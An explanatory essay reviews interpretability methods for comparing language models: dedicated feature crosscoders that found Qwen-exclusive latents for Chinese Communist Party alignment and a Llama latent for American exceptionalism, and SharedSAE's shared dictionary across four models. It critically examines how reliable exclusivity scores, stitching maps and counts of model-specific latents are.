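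$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{e_1 + e_2}{\sqrt 2} + \alpha\, e_3 \qquad\qquad \alpha = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

The correct answer would be $e_3$.

| Frequency of the rare feature, relative to each common one | Cosine between its translation and Qwen's own direction |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.71 |
| One tenth | 0.10 |
| One hundredth | 0.01 |

Steering Qwen with the translation of a rare feature would mostly strengthen the two common features. The latent would then score 5, even though Qwen has its own direction for the rare feature.

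Chen and colleagues saw transfer failures that fit this explanation. They took vectors that make a model answer in a particular language and transferred them between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For some languages, the transferred vector worked about as well as one computed in the receiving model, but for others it barely worked. Transfer tended to work better for common languages. They measured success against the receiving model's own vector, so that model's inability to use a language could not alone explain a failure.

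In GPT-2, Chen and colleagues also found that features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly, while structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred more consistently. They mapped only between models from the same family, with the same tokenizer, and left pairs from different families for later work. A map from Llama to Qwen probably fails at least as often.

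The printed formula for translating a decoder vector may add another error. It is

$$d' = W d + b$$

where $W$ is the map's matrix and $b$ its offset. The offset belongs in the translation of a whole activation, but steering adds a difference between two activations, and there it cancels:

$$\left(W(h + s\,d) + b\right) - \left(W h + b\right) = s\,W d$$

Chen and colleagues therefore leave out the offset when they translate steering vectors. If the code that computes the exclusivity score includes it, every translated latent contains the same irrelevant vector. If the offset were as long as $Wd$ and orthogonal to it, the translated latent would have a cosine of 0.71 with the intended direction. If the offset were three times as long, that cosine would fall to 0.32, and the translations of two unrelated latents would have a cosine of 0.9 with each other.

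The published examples suggest something like this. One Llama latent concerns floating islands, and steering with it makes Llama describe itself as a floating island resort. When steered with the translation, Qwen repeats phrases about "the user" until its answer breaks down. Claude gave the pair the lowest similarity rating, so the latent counts as highly exclusive to Llama. But Qwen almost certainly has the concept of a floating island, and its answer doesn't move towards any other clear subject, so the translation probably failed. Qwen drifts into phrases about "the user" in three of the five published examples, including one where the latent concerned legal language. A common offset would explain this, but Qwen may just break down that way whenever the steering is too strong. Steering Qwen with $b$ alone would distinguish the two explanations.

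Qwen may also represent the feature in a form no single vector can reproduce. If it spreads the feature over several directions that always rise together, their sum is one direction, and a good map can find it. But if it uses different directions in different contexts, or a curved arrangement like the circle for days of the week, the latent can score 5 even though Qwen represents the information.

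A steering vector can also have the correct direction but no visible effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken found Qwen latents for the Falun Gong religious movement and the origins of COVID-19 that fired on clear subjects but did not consistently steer Qwen itself. If a latent can fail to steer its own model, its failure to steer the other model doesn't show that the other model lacks the feature.

Even a moderate failure rate could make most of the perfect scores wrong. Suppose that 10 per cent of the reserved latents are truly exclusive and the map fails on 40 per cent of features that both models have. Out of 100 reserved latents, the 10 exclusive ones and 36 of the others would then score 5, so 36 of the 46 perfect scores, or 78 per cent, would be wrong.

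The stitching map's real failure rate can be measured. Bhatia and colleagues compare their linear probes with identical ones trained on shuffled labels, which shows how a probe performs when the labels carry no information. The three persona vectors could serve as a similar control here, because they work in Qwen when the crosscoder's shared latents translate them. If the stitching map failed to transfer them, a score of 5 would be weak evidence that a latent is exclusive.

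The comparison between the DFC and the standard crosscoder is more reliable than the individual scores, because the same map translated both sets of latents. It would be misleading only if the DFC's reserved latents were harder to translate for some other reason, such as firing less often.

### From thousands of latents to eight

The researchers could not inspect every reserved latent by hand, so they first had Claude describe what each one responds to and kept those whose descriptions matched the triggering text well. Claude also flagged latents whose descriptions suggested harmful or concerning content. The researchers chose their main findings from the flagged latents, selecting those with clear descriptions and clear steering effects.

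| | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved latents still firing | 5,929 | 5,178 | 6,505 | 6,532 |
| Also interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Presented as main findings | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

This leaves 8 out of about 20,000 interpretable latents. The flagging prompt covered subjects such as bias, censorship, deception, violence and sexual content, so a difference in how two models do arithmetic or tell jokes would probably have been filtered out. The count is therefore not an estimate of how rare real differences are. The filter also makes the method less able to find behaviours that nobody has thought to test for, because someone first has to list the kinds of behaviour that matter.

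The most prominent Qwen latent concerns alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Unsteered Qwen declines to answer a question about the Tiananmen Square protests. Strengthening the latent produces pro-government statements, and weakening it produces a more candid account. Three narrower Qwen latents concern Hong Kong's status, Taiwan, and Chinese lending to developing countries. In Llama, strengthening a latent for American exceptionalism turns balanced answers into claims of American superiority, while weakening it has no recognizable effect.

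These subjects were partly expected. Anthropic's research summary *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains that earlier evidence of censorship in a DeepSeek model motivated the comparison of Llama and Qwen. A less expected find was a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that affects how readily the model declines requests for copyrighted text.

The researchers steered with the two main political latents on 30 prompts each and had Claude rate the answers. Each latent strongly changed the ratings in its own model, while the answers stayed coherent, but had almost no effect in the other model. When the prompts concerned other countries, Qwen's steered answers mentioned the Communist Party and Llama's mentioned the United States, so neither latent seems to represent propaganda or patriotism in general. However, some of the Llama examples used four to ten times the latent's highest natural activation, and many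 latents about the United States might have the same effect at that strength.

The lack of effect in the other model is not fully independent evidence that the latent is exclusive. A reserved latent has no decoder vector there, so the vector used must have come from outside the crosscoder, presumably from the stitching map. If so, the result has the same weakness as the exclusivity score. A stronger test would compute a vector within Llama by contrasting its activations on pro-government and neutral texts about China. If that vector made Llama write pro-government text, Llama would have a usable direction that the map missed.

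The second comparison found another latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, in the DeepSeek model. Anthropic takes this as confirmation that the method can find similar behaviours across models. The result shows that the method can find such a latent again when the comparison model changes, but the DeepSeek model may have inherited the feature from Qwen.

GPT-OSS also had a latent that makes the model identify itself as ChatGPT, although it did so reliably only after the model's answers had begun to lose coherence. Like the other latents in the second comparison, this latent scored 5. But in two of the published Llama and Qwen examples, Qwen produced text saying it was trained by OpenAI when steered with latents for unrelated subjects. The DeepSeek model is closely related to Qwen and may well be able to produce similar text.

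### Hiking trails and Django

Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most latents identified as exclusive do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. They published a random sample of latents with the maximum score of 5. The Llama latents respond to hiking trails, severe winter weather, travel advice and small connecting words in descriptions of database queries. The Qwen latents respond to leap years, marriage customs, software installation and Django, a popular tool for building websites. Both models very likely represent all of these subjects.

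Many of the flagged latents also have counterparts in the other model. Both reserved groups contain latents for hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. Claude flagged 51 hacking-related latents in Qwen and 35 in Llama, and 60 violence-related latents in Qwen and 96 in Llama. The second pair of models shows the same pattern. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen similar mirroring between Claude and its fine-tunes, so it occurs in both closely related and dissimilar models.

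Llama and Qwen refuse prompts with such content in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms, with a single latent in one corresponding to several in the other. Another possible cause is that the DFC reserved more exclusive latents than there are exclusive features.

The shared latents are further evidence that these subjects aren't exclusive to either model. The ten that translated Llama's evil persona include latents for torture, manipulation and prompts that try to bypass safety measures. The reserved latents on these subjects may still represent finer distinctions.

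The researchers found no such twins for the political latents, meaning no Llama-exclusive latent for Chinese government narratives and no Qwen-exclusive latent for American exceptionalism. This makes the political latents more credible than those for hacking or violence. However, the other model could still represent the same content, which the crosscoder may capture in shared latents or leave in the reconstruction error.

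### Which latents return in another run

The paper gives two sets of figures for how reliably the political latents reappear. American exceptionalism appears in two of the three DFCs that each reserved 5 per cent of latents per model and differed only in their random seed. It appears in four of five when the count also includes one DFC that reserved 3 per cent and one that reserved 1 per cent.

| Subject of the latent | 5% reserved, three seeds | 3% reserved | 1% reserved | All five runs |
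|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | 3 | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 2 | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Chinese lending abroad | 2 | Yes | No | 3 |
| Hong Kong | 2 | No | No | 2 |
| Taiwan | 2 | No | No | 2 |
| Five other political subjects, each | 1 | No | No | 1 |

Anthropic reports that the two latents were rediscovered in five and four of the five runs, but only three of the runs had the same settings. The totals also depend on how similar two latents must be to count as the same. One run's latent for the Chinese Communist Party responds to China's government and protests, while another's responds to authoritarian governments and censorship in general, with a focus on communist regimes. In the run that reserved 3 per cent, the latent counted as American exceptionalism responds to persuasive political language, particularly strong claims about American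 politics and achievements. The latents from the five runs therefore match more in broad subject than in particular direction.

The American exceptionalism latent was missing from one of the three runs that differed only in their seed. Llama was the same model in all three, so whatever the latent captured was still in Llama. The DFC from the run without the latent must have put it in a shared latent, combined it with something else or left it in the reconstruction error. Finding it in a shared latent with a sizeable Qwen decoder vector would be evidence against calling the feature exclusive to Llama. Searching that run's shared latents would test this without training another crosscoder.

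In its single training run, the standard crosscoder found a related Qwen latent about authoritarian regimes and a Llama latent about American political debate. These ranked 1,898th and 6,063rd by norm ratio, so an auditor who checked the 500 most extreme latents would have missed both. The smallest DFC reserved only 1,310 latents per model and still had latents for both main subjects. The DFC therefore gives an auditor a much shorter list to search, which is a practical advantage even if some of its labels are wrong.

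### A direction or a concept

Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama's representations contain no direct linear counterpart to Qwen's direction. They allow that Llama may still have learned the concept. Anthropic's summary goes further and describes the feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party as absent from the American models.

The exclusivity score does not support even the narrower claim that Llama has no linear counterpart. Showing that would require searching Llama's activations for a direction with the same effect, whereas the score shows only that one translated vector did not have that effect. A map that translates rare features badly would give this result whether or not Llama had such a direction.

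The triggers of the Qwen latent also suggest that the two models may differ less in what they represent than in how they use it. Claude's description of the latent mentions Chinese human rights issues, political dissent and the persecution of activists and religious groups, which Llama very probably represents too. The name "CCP alignment" comes mainly from the effect of steering Qwen with the latent. Both models may therefore represent the same sensitive subjects, while only Qwen's later layers turn them into a refusal or an official position. A crosscoder trained on one middle layer of each model would not show where the subject becomes linked to the response.

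For some audits, it matters little whether a latent is exclusive to Qwen. The steering results in Qwen show whether it censors certain subjects and which direction controls this, even if Llama has a matching direction, but they don't show what Qwen has that Llama lacks.

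## Four language models in one dictionary: how many latents belong to one model

A DFC fixes the number of exclusive latents before training, so that number can't show how many features each model has that the other lacks. SharedSAE, from Ognev and colleagues, reserves no exclusive latents, and its training pushes four unrelated models to use the same latents. The researchers built it so that one set of labels could serve many models, but it also lets them count the latents that only one model uses.

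The four models are base models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. Each has its own tokenizer. The researchers collected activations about 85 per cent of the way through each model, at 4 million positions in English web text where all four tokenizers had reached the same point in the text. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at each position.

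### How SharedSAE selects latents

A crosscoder gives each latent one activation value for all models. In SharedSAE, each model has its own encoder, decoder and activation values, and the models share only the set of active latents.

Scale makes this choice difficult, because the models' typical activation lengths differ by three orders of magnitude. Suppose two latents have activations of 3,000 and 50 in Gemma, and two others have activations of 3 and 2 in Llama. If the method simply added up the activations, Gemma's weaker latent would beat Llama's stronger one. SharedSAE therefore divides each model's list of activations $a_m$ by its length before adding:

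$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right)$$

The latents in $I$ are active for every model at that position, and each model keeps its original activation values for them. Ognev and colleagues call each term of the sum a vote. In a smaller trial run without the division, Gemma supplied 93 per cent of the total vote, and Llama and OLMo less than 1 per cent each. With the division, each model supplied about a quarter. Scaling the models' activations to the same typical length, the usual remedy in crosscoders, overcorrected, reducing Gemma's share to 7 per cent and raising Llama's to 40. Activations of equal length therefore don't guarantee equal influence over which latents fire.

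A common choice of latents doesn't make them mean the same thing. One latent could stand for legal language in Llama and for long sentences in Qwen, as long as the two tend to occur together. Cross-reconstruction discourages this. Training takes one model's activation values, rescales them to another model's size, and passes them through the other model's decoder. Apart from a small term that revives inactive latents, the loss is

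$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_m E(m \to m) + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{m \neq m'} E(m \to m')$$

where $E(m \to m')$ is the squared error in reconstructing model $m'$ from the activation values of model $m$, relative to the squared length of the activation.

On about half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four, which prepares each encoder to work without the others. With Gemma selecting alone, its reconstruction recovered only 15.5 per cent of the variance if training had omitted these steps, compared with 72.7 per cent if training had included them. Counting exclusive latents also requires letting each model select alone to see which latents it would use, because when all four vote together, every active latent is active for all of them by design.

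### The same four models under other methods

Ognev and colleagues trained several other dictionaries on the same activations, two of them with methods from research on image models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) introduced USAE, in which one randomly chosen model encodes each batch and every model's decoder reconstructs its own activations from that code. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) uses a common vote and cross-reconstruction, as SharedSAE does, but doesn't balance the votes or train models to select alone. The table gives the fraction of variance explained (FVE) for each model.

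| Dictionary | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 | OLMo 2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate SAE for each model | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.868 |
| SharedSAE, each model selecting alone | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.821 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.787 |
| SPARC, common vote | 0.769 | 0.765 | 0.763 | 0.631 |
| SPARC, each model selecting alone | 0.747 | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.251 |
| Crosscoder | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.233 |

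The crosscoder did worst, missing more than three quarters of the variance in Gemma's activations. If the activations had been left unscaled, Gemma would have dominated the squared error and been reconstructed best, so the researchers probably rescaled them, though they don't explain how. Gemma may then have had too little influence over which latents fired, as in the trial with rescaled inputs. Sharing one activation value per latent across the four models may also have hurt reconstruction, because the models rarely represent something with the same relative strength on every token.

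Ognev and colleagues do not count the crosscoder's exclusive latents, and such a count would be hard to trust. A latent could lack a Gemma decoder vector simply because the crosscoder reconstructs so little of Gemma. The exclusive latents in the DFC for Llama and Qwen were easier to trust because that DFC recovered most of the variance.

The methods also give different estimates of how much the models share. The researchers correlated each latent's activations between pairs of models and compared the 50 positions where it fired most strongly in each model. For the separate SAEs, they paired each latent with its best match in the other model's dictionary.

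| Each model selecting alone | SharedSAE | USAE | SPARC | Separate SAEs, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median correlation between models | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Median overlap of the top 50 positions | 31.5 | 28 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Latents selected by all four models, of 128 | 59 | 49.5 | 49 | – |

At a typical position, all four models selected 49 of the same latents, although SPARC's first two figures alone suggest that the models have almost nothing in common. The zeros come from the rarely used part of the dictionary. When the models selected latents independently, Gemma used 7,719 different latents and OLMo used 31,097, while the common vote used only 7,599. About three quarters of the dictionary therefore played almost no part in the common vote, and the models didn't agree on these latents. An auditor could easily mistake the latents that OLMo used and Gemma did not for features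 that Gemma lacks.

The comparison somewhat favours SharedSAE, because SharedSAE's creators ran it and the agreement figures for USAE and SPARC come from shorter training runs. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, changing one component of their own method at a time. They used the image model DINO and the image and text encoders of CLIP. To measure whether a latent has the same meaning across encoders, they compared the labels of the 50 examples on which it fires most in each encoder, with identical labels scoring 1.

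| Selection of latents | Cross-reconstruction | Latents active in only one or two encoders | Overlap in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Yes | 0% | 0.80 |
| Common | No | 0.2% | 0.73 |
| Separate | Yes | 56.4% | 0.26 |
| Separate | No | 14.3% | 0.17 |
| USAE | – | 51.3% | 0.22 |

The share of latents missing from at least one encoder ranged from none to more than half, even though the encoders never changed. A common selection practically forces this share to zero, so the 0 per cent result is little evidence about the encoders. In the fourth row, about 86 per cent of latents were active in all three encoders but represented largely different things in each, so a latent that every model uses may not represent a shared feature.

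Thasarathan and colleagues reported that DINOv2 has features that two other image models lack. Since USAE leaves so many latents one-sided, some of those features may be artifacts of the method. Zhu and Luo (2026) acknowledge a similar problem in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. Their method learns one shared dictionary and a private one for each model. How latents are divided between them depends on a penalty weight, and they know of no principled way to choose it.

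### Counting the latents of one model

To classify SharedSAE's latents, Ognev and colleagues had each model select latents on its own and recorded which ones it used on at least 0.1 per cent of tokens. They did this on samples of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens.

| Models that use the latent on at least 0.1% of tokens | 20,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 9,987 | 10,776 |
| Two or three | 1,877 | 1,650 |
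| One | 1,397 | 1,144 |
| None | 19,490 | 19,190 |

About 8 per cent of the latents above the threshold in the larger sample, 1,144 in all, belong to one model. The smaller sample had 1,397 such latents. Of these, 305 (22 per cent) still belonged to one model in the larger sample, 36 per cent were shared, and 42 per cent fell below the threshold everywhere. Nearly three quarters of the 1,144 therefore had a different label in the smaller sample. By contrast, 92 per cent of the latents used by all four models kept their label.

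Chance alone can produce such labels. In 20,000 tokens, the threshold is 20 firings. Suppose a latent fires at the same true rate of 0.08 per cent in all four models, so the expected count is 16 firings in each. Sometimes one model will reach 20 by chance while the other three stay below it, and the latent will then appear specific to that model. The table gives the probability of this for several rates, assuming each model's firings fall on random tokens independently of the others.

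| True rate in all four models | Labelled specific in 20,000 tokens | Labelled specific in 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.08% | 40% | 7% |
| 0.10% | 22% | 24% |
| 0.12% | 2% | 0% |

More data narrows the range of rates at which the error occurs but doesn't remove it near the threshold. This may be why the larger sample produced so many new specific latents. The real models are run on the same text and often fire together, which makes false labels rarer than in the table. But a latent for a particular subject may fire many times in one document and nowhere else, so its counts vary more than random ones would. The alignment procedure yielded about 348 positions per piece of text, so the smaller sample covers only about 58 pieces.

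The same problem affects any label based on how often each model uses a latent, most of all for rare latents. But rare latents are often shared. For example, a latent in an earlier version of the dictionary responded to the word "free" and fired about 50 times per 100,000 tokens. The 15 positions where it fired most strongly were the same in all four models.

Under the common vote, the activations of the 1,144 specific latents had a median correlation of 0.84 between models, which suggests that the other models could use them too. But the common vote partly forces this agreement, and the correlation can't be measured for latents it never selects. So the researchers took the 66 specific latents with a correlation below 0.2 or no measurable correlation, and computed the encoders' responses without the selection step. For each latent, they checked whether any other model responded at the 50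 positions where the latent was strongest in its own model.

For 41 of the 66 latents, another model also responded, and for one more, another model responded weakly. The remaining 24 had essentially no response in any other model. They make up 0.07 per cent of the dictionary, and 21 of them belong to Gemma, the model with the extreme activation scale. The Gemma latents could represent real peculiarities of that model or a remaining problem with fitting it, and the test can't tell which.

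### Two dictionaries of the same model

The correlation of 0.44 between SAEs trained separately on different models partly reflects noise from dictionary training. To measure this noise, Ognev and colleagues trained two SAEs on Qwen3 from different random seeds and matched them in the same way. The median correlation was 0.77, so about two fifths of the shortfall between 0.44 and a perfect correlation appears even when both SAEs are trained on the same model. This estimate comes from one pair of seeds on one model, but other researchers have found the same instability on a larger scale.

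Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, had only 30 per cent of their latents in common. Comparing Llama with itself in this way would lead someone to call 70 per cent of its latents exclusive. In nine smaller SAEs of Pythia 160M, about 35 per cent of one dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents still had clear meanings. TopK dictionaries also varied more between seeds than those with an L1 penalty, so the family of rules that prevents shrinkage may increase the noise from variation between seeds.

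A latent that fails to reappear in another dictionary may still represent something that dictionary captures. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). Latents that almost never reappeared fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for those that almost always did. Removing the rarely reappearing latents worsened the reconstruction only slightly, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every run.

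A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one dictionary covers a three-dimensional region with the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Another uses

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1) \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2) \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$$

These directions are also at right angles to each other and cover the same region, but no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other. Both teams used a threshold of 0.7, so all three latents would count as missing from the other dictionary.

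A crosscoder learns a single dictionary, which avoids the mismatch between two. It can still divide such a region differently in each run, which may be why some of the political latents for Llama and Qwen did not appear in every run.

### What a linear map recovers

Without using a dictionary, Ognev and colleagues fitted a linear map between the activations of each of the 12 ordered pairs of models on 1.7 million positions. On average, the maps recovered 61.0 per cent of the variance in the target model. Passing one model's SharedSAE activations through another model's decoder recovered an average of 72.6 per cent and outperformed the linear map on every pair.

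The first figure is useful evidence of similarity, because training the map could not create shared features in the models. More than half of the variance in one model can be predicted linearly from a model trained by a different organisation. But the maps miss 39 per cent of the variance. The exclusivity score for Llama and Qwen relied on nearly the same kind of map, so the features that map failed to transfer may well have been in the variance such maps miss.

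SharedSAE's lead over the linear maps is less impressive than it looks because its cross-reconstruction used information from the target model, both to help select the latents and to rescale their activation values at each position. In the smaller trial runs, replacing this rescaling with one learned constant per model lowered the recovered variance from 60.2 to 54.5 per cent, a loss about half the size of the lead.

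A stricter test removed both advantages. The researchers selected the latents using one model alone, fixed the scale in advance, and inserted the result into the target model as it predicted text. On their scale, 0 meant predictions were no more accurate than when the target's activations were replaced with their average, and 1 meant they were as accurate as before the insertion. The other model's activations scored 0.94 on average, and the target's own SharedSAE activations scored between 0.95 and 0.97. Most of the information the target uses for ordinary prediction can therefore come from another model, though the target's predicted probabilities changed about twice as much as with its own SharedSAE activations.

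### Can the training create the sharing?

SharedSAE's loss rewards sharing so strongly that it could hide real differences between models. The researchers fix every decoder vector at length 1, so every latent has a vector in every model, and relative decoder norms carry no information. If a latent represents a feature that only Qwen has, it helps reconstruct Qwen's activations but adds an irrelevant vector whenever training uses them to reconstruct another model's.

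The loss formula shows how large this effect is. Suppose all four models have activations of the same length, a feature found only in Qwen has strength 1, and the latent's vectors in the other three models are at right angles to whatever is left to reconstruct there. If the latent fires at full strength, it lowers Qwen's part of the loss by 1/4 and raises the cross-reconstruction part by 3/12, so the two effects cancel. Firing at half strength is best, but it lowers the total loss by only 1/8. A latent for a feature that all four models have lowers it by 2, or 16 times as much. Without cross-reconstruction, the factor is 4 for four models and 2 for two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe even the factor of 2 as a built-in preference for shared latents.

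SharedSAE will therefore learn few exclusive features even if many exist, so the 24 latents left after the last test are not an estimate of their true number. Many features could be missing without noticeably harming the reconstruction, because a feature that occurs on 0.1 per cent of tokens and accounts for 1 per cent of the variance there contributes only 0.001 per cent of the total variance. Separate SAEs recover 2.8 percentage points more variance than SharedSAE on average, and 2,800 such missing features in each model could account for that gap.

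The researchers tested the effect of cross-reconstruction by training without it, again in the smaller setup:

| | With cross-reconstruction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of each model from its own activations, relative to a separate SAE | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| Variance recovered in the other models | 60.2% | 4.2% |
| Median correlation between models | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Overlap of the top 50 positions | 20 | 10 |

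Each model's own reconstruction is practically the same with or without the extra loss term. As with latent decoupling, the activations alone don't favour one dictionary over the other, so the extra term determines which one is learned. The linear maps showed that the models are related, despite the 4.2 per cent figure. Without the extra term, the loss doesn't reward the dictionary for making one model's activation values usable in another.

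Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training directly encourages two of their measures, common selection and correlated activations. They first reply that training never optimised the meaning of the latents. They described each of 90 latents four times, each time using only one model's strongest examples, and for 88 of them the four descriptions named the same concept. But most of the 90 were widely used and well correlated, so the result is weak evidence about less widely used or less correlated latents.

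They also added new models after training. They froze the choices of the original models and trained only an encoder and decoder for the new one. In four trials that each left out one of the original models and added it later, the added model's reconstruction averaged 98 per cent of a separate SAE's. A Tencent model from outside the original four reached 101 per cent. This is their best reply, because the old latents could not adapt to the new model. The reconstruction score still measures variance, though, so a rare exclusive feature would hardly affect it.

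A third check used artificial data with 512 known concepts in three simulated models. A shared dictionary recovered the concepts as well as separate dictionaries did. The researchers do not report a version with concepts that belong to only one model, which would be needed to address the objection.

Some evidence that models are similar doesn't depend on a shared dictionary. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compares five models using the distances between each model's activations for 160 passages of text. In the final layer, these distances had an average rank correlation of about 0.65 between models, compared with roughly zero when the passages were shuffled. This is evidence that the models arrange the passages in a similar way overall, but a model could have thousands of rare features of its own without changing those distances much.

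Models could also differ in ways that no linear dictionary represents well. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) separates the representations of several models into a shared part, which simple linear classifiers can decode, and a private part, which they mostly can't. The private part still depends on the shared part in nonlinear ways. If language models have a similar division, SharedSAE would find the shared part more easily than the private part, regardless of its loss.

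### Shared latents with different uses

Even a correctly matched latent may function differently in each model. Ognev and colleagues scored latents on how well they track the text a model reads and on how they affect the text it writes. Between models, the first score had an average correlation of 0.52 and the second 0.48. They also strengthened 280 latents in each model and listed the 30 words or word pieces whose probability rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 19 per cent, compared with zero for mismatched latents. Differences in language and tokenizer lower this figure. For example, one latent for rock layers promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. The researchers conclude that the models use shared latents in partly different ways.

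Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, argue more broadly that similar representations don't imply similar reasoning. They gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They compared the models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, regardless of the coordinates each model uses. They split each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The average score was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

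If this split is right, comparing middle layers makes models look more alike than they are. But the evidence on depth is mixed. Usama and Chang also report a score of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate comparison, so the drop seems to depend on how they divide the layers. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, agreement was lowest a quarter of the way through the models and rose again by the final layer.

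High similarity scores also need a baseline, because models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained models. Much of the similarity thus comes from the architecture. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* shuffles the inputs, which would not reveal this.

Usama and Chang also trained a classifier to predict from one model's activations whether its answer would be correct, then applied it to another model. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions it relied on changed between 1.5 and 5.5 per cent of answers, depending on the problems tested. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. However, the classifier was only slightly more accurate than guessing, so it had found little shared information to remove.
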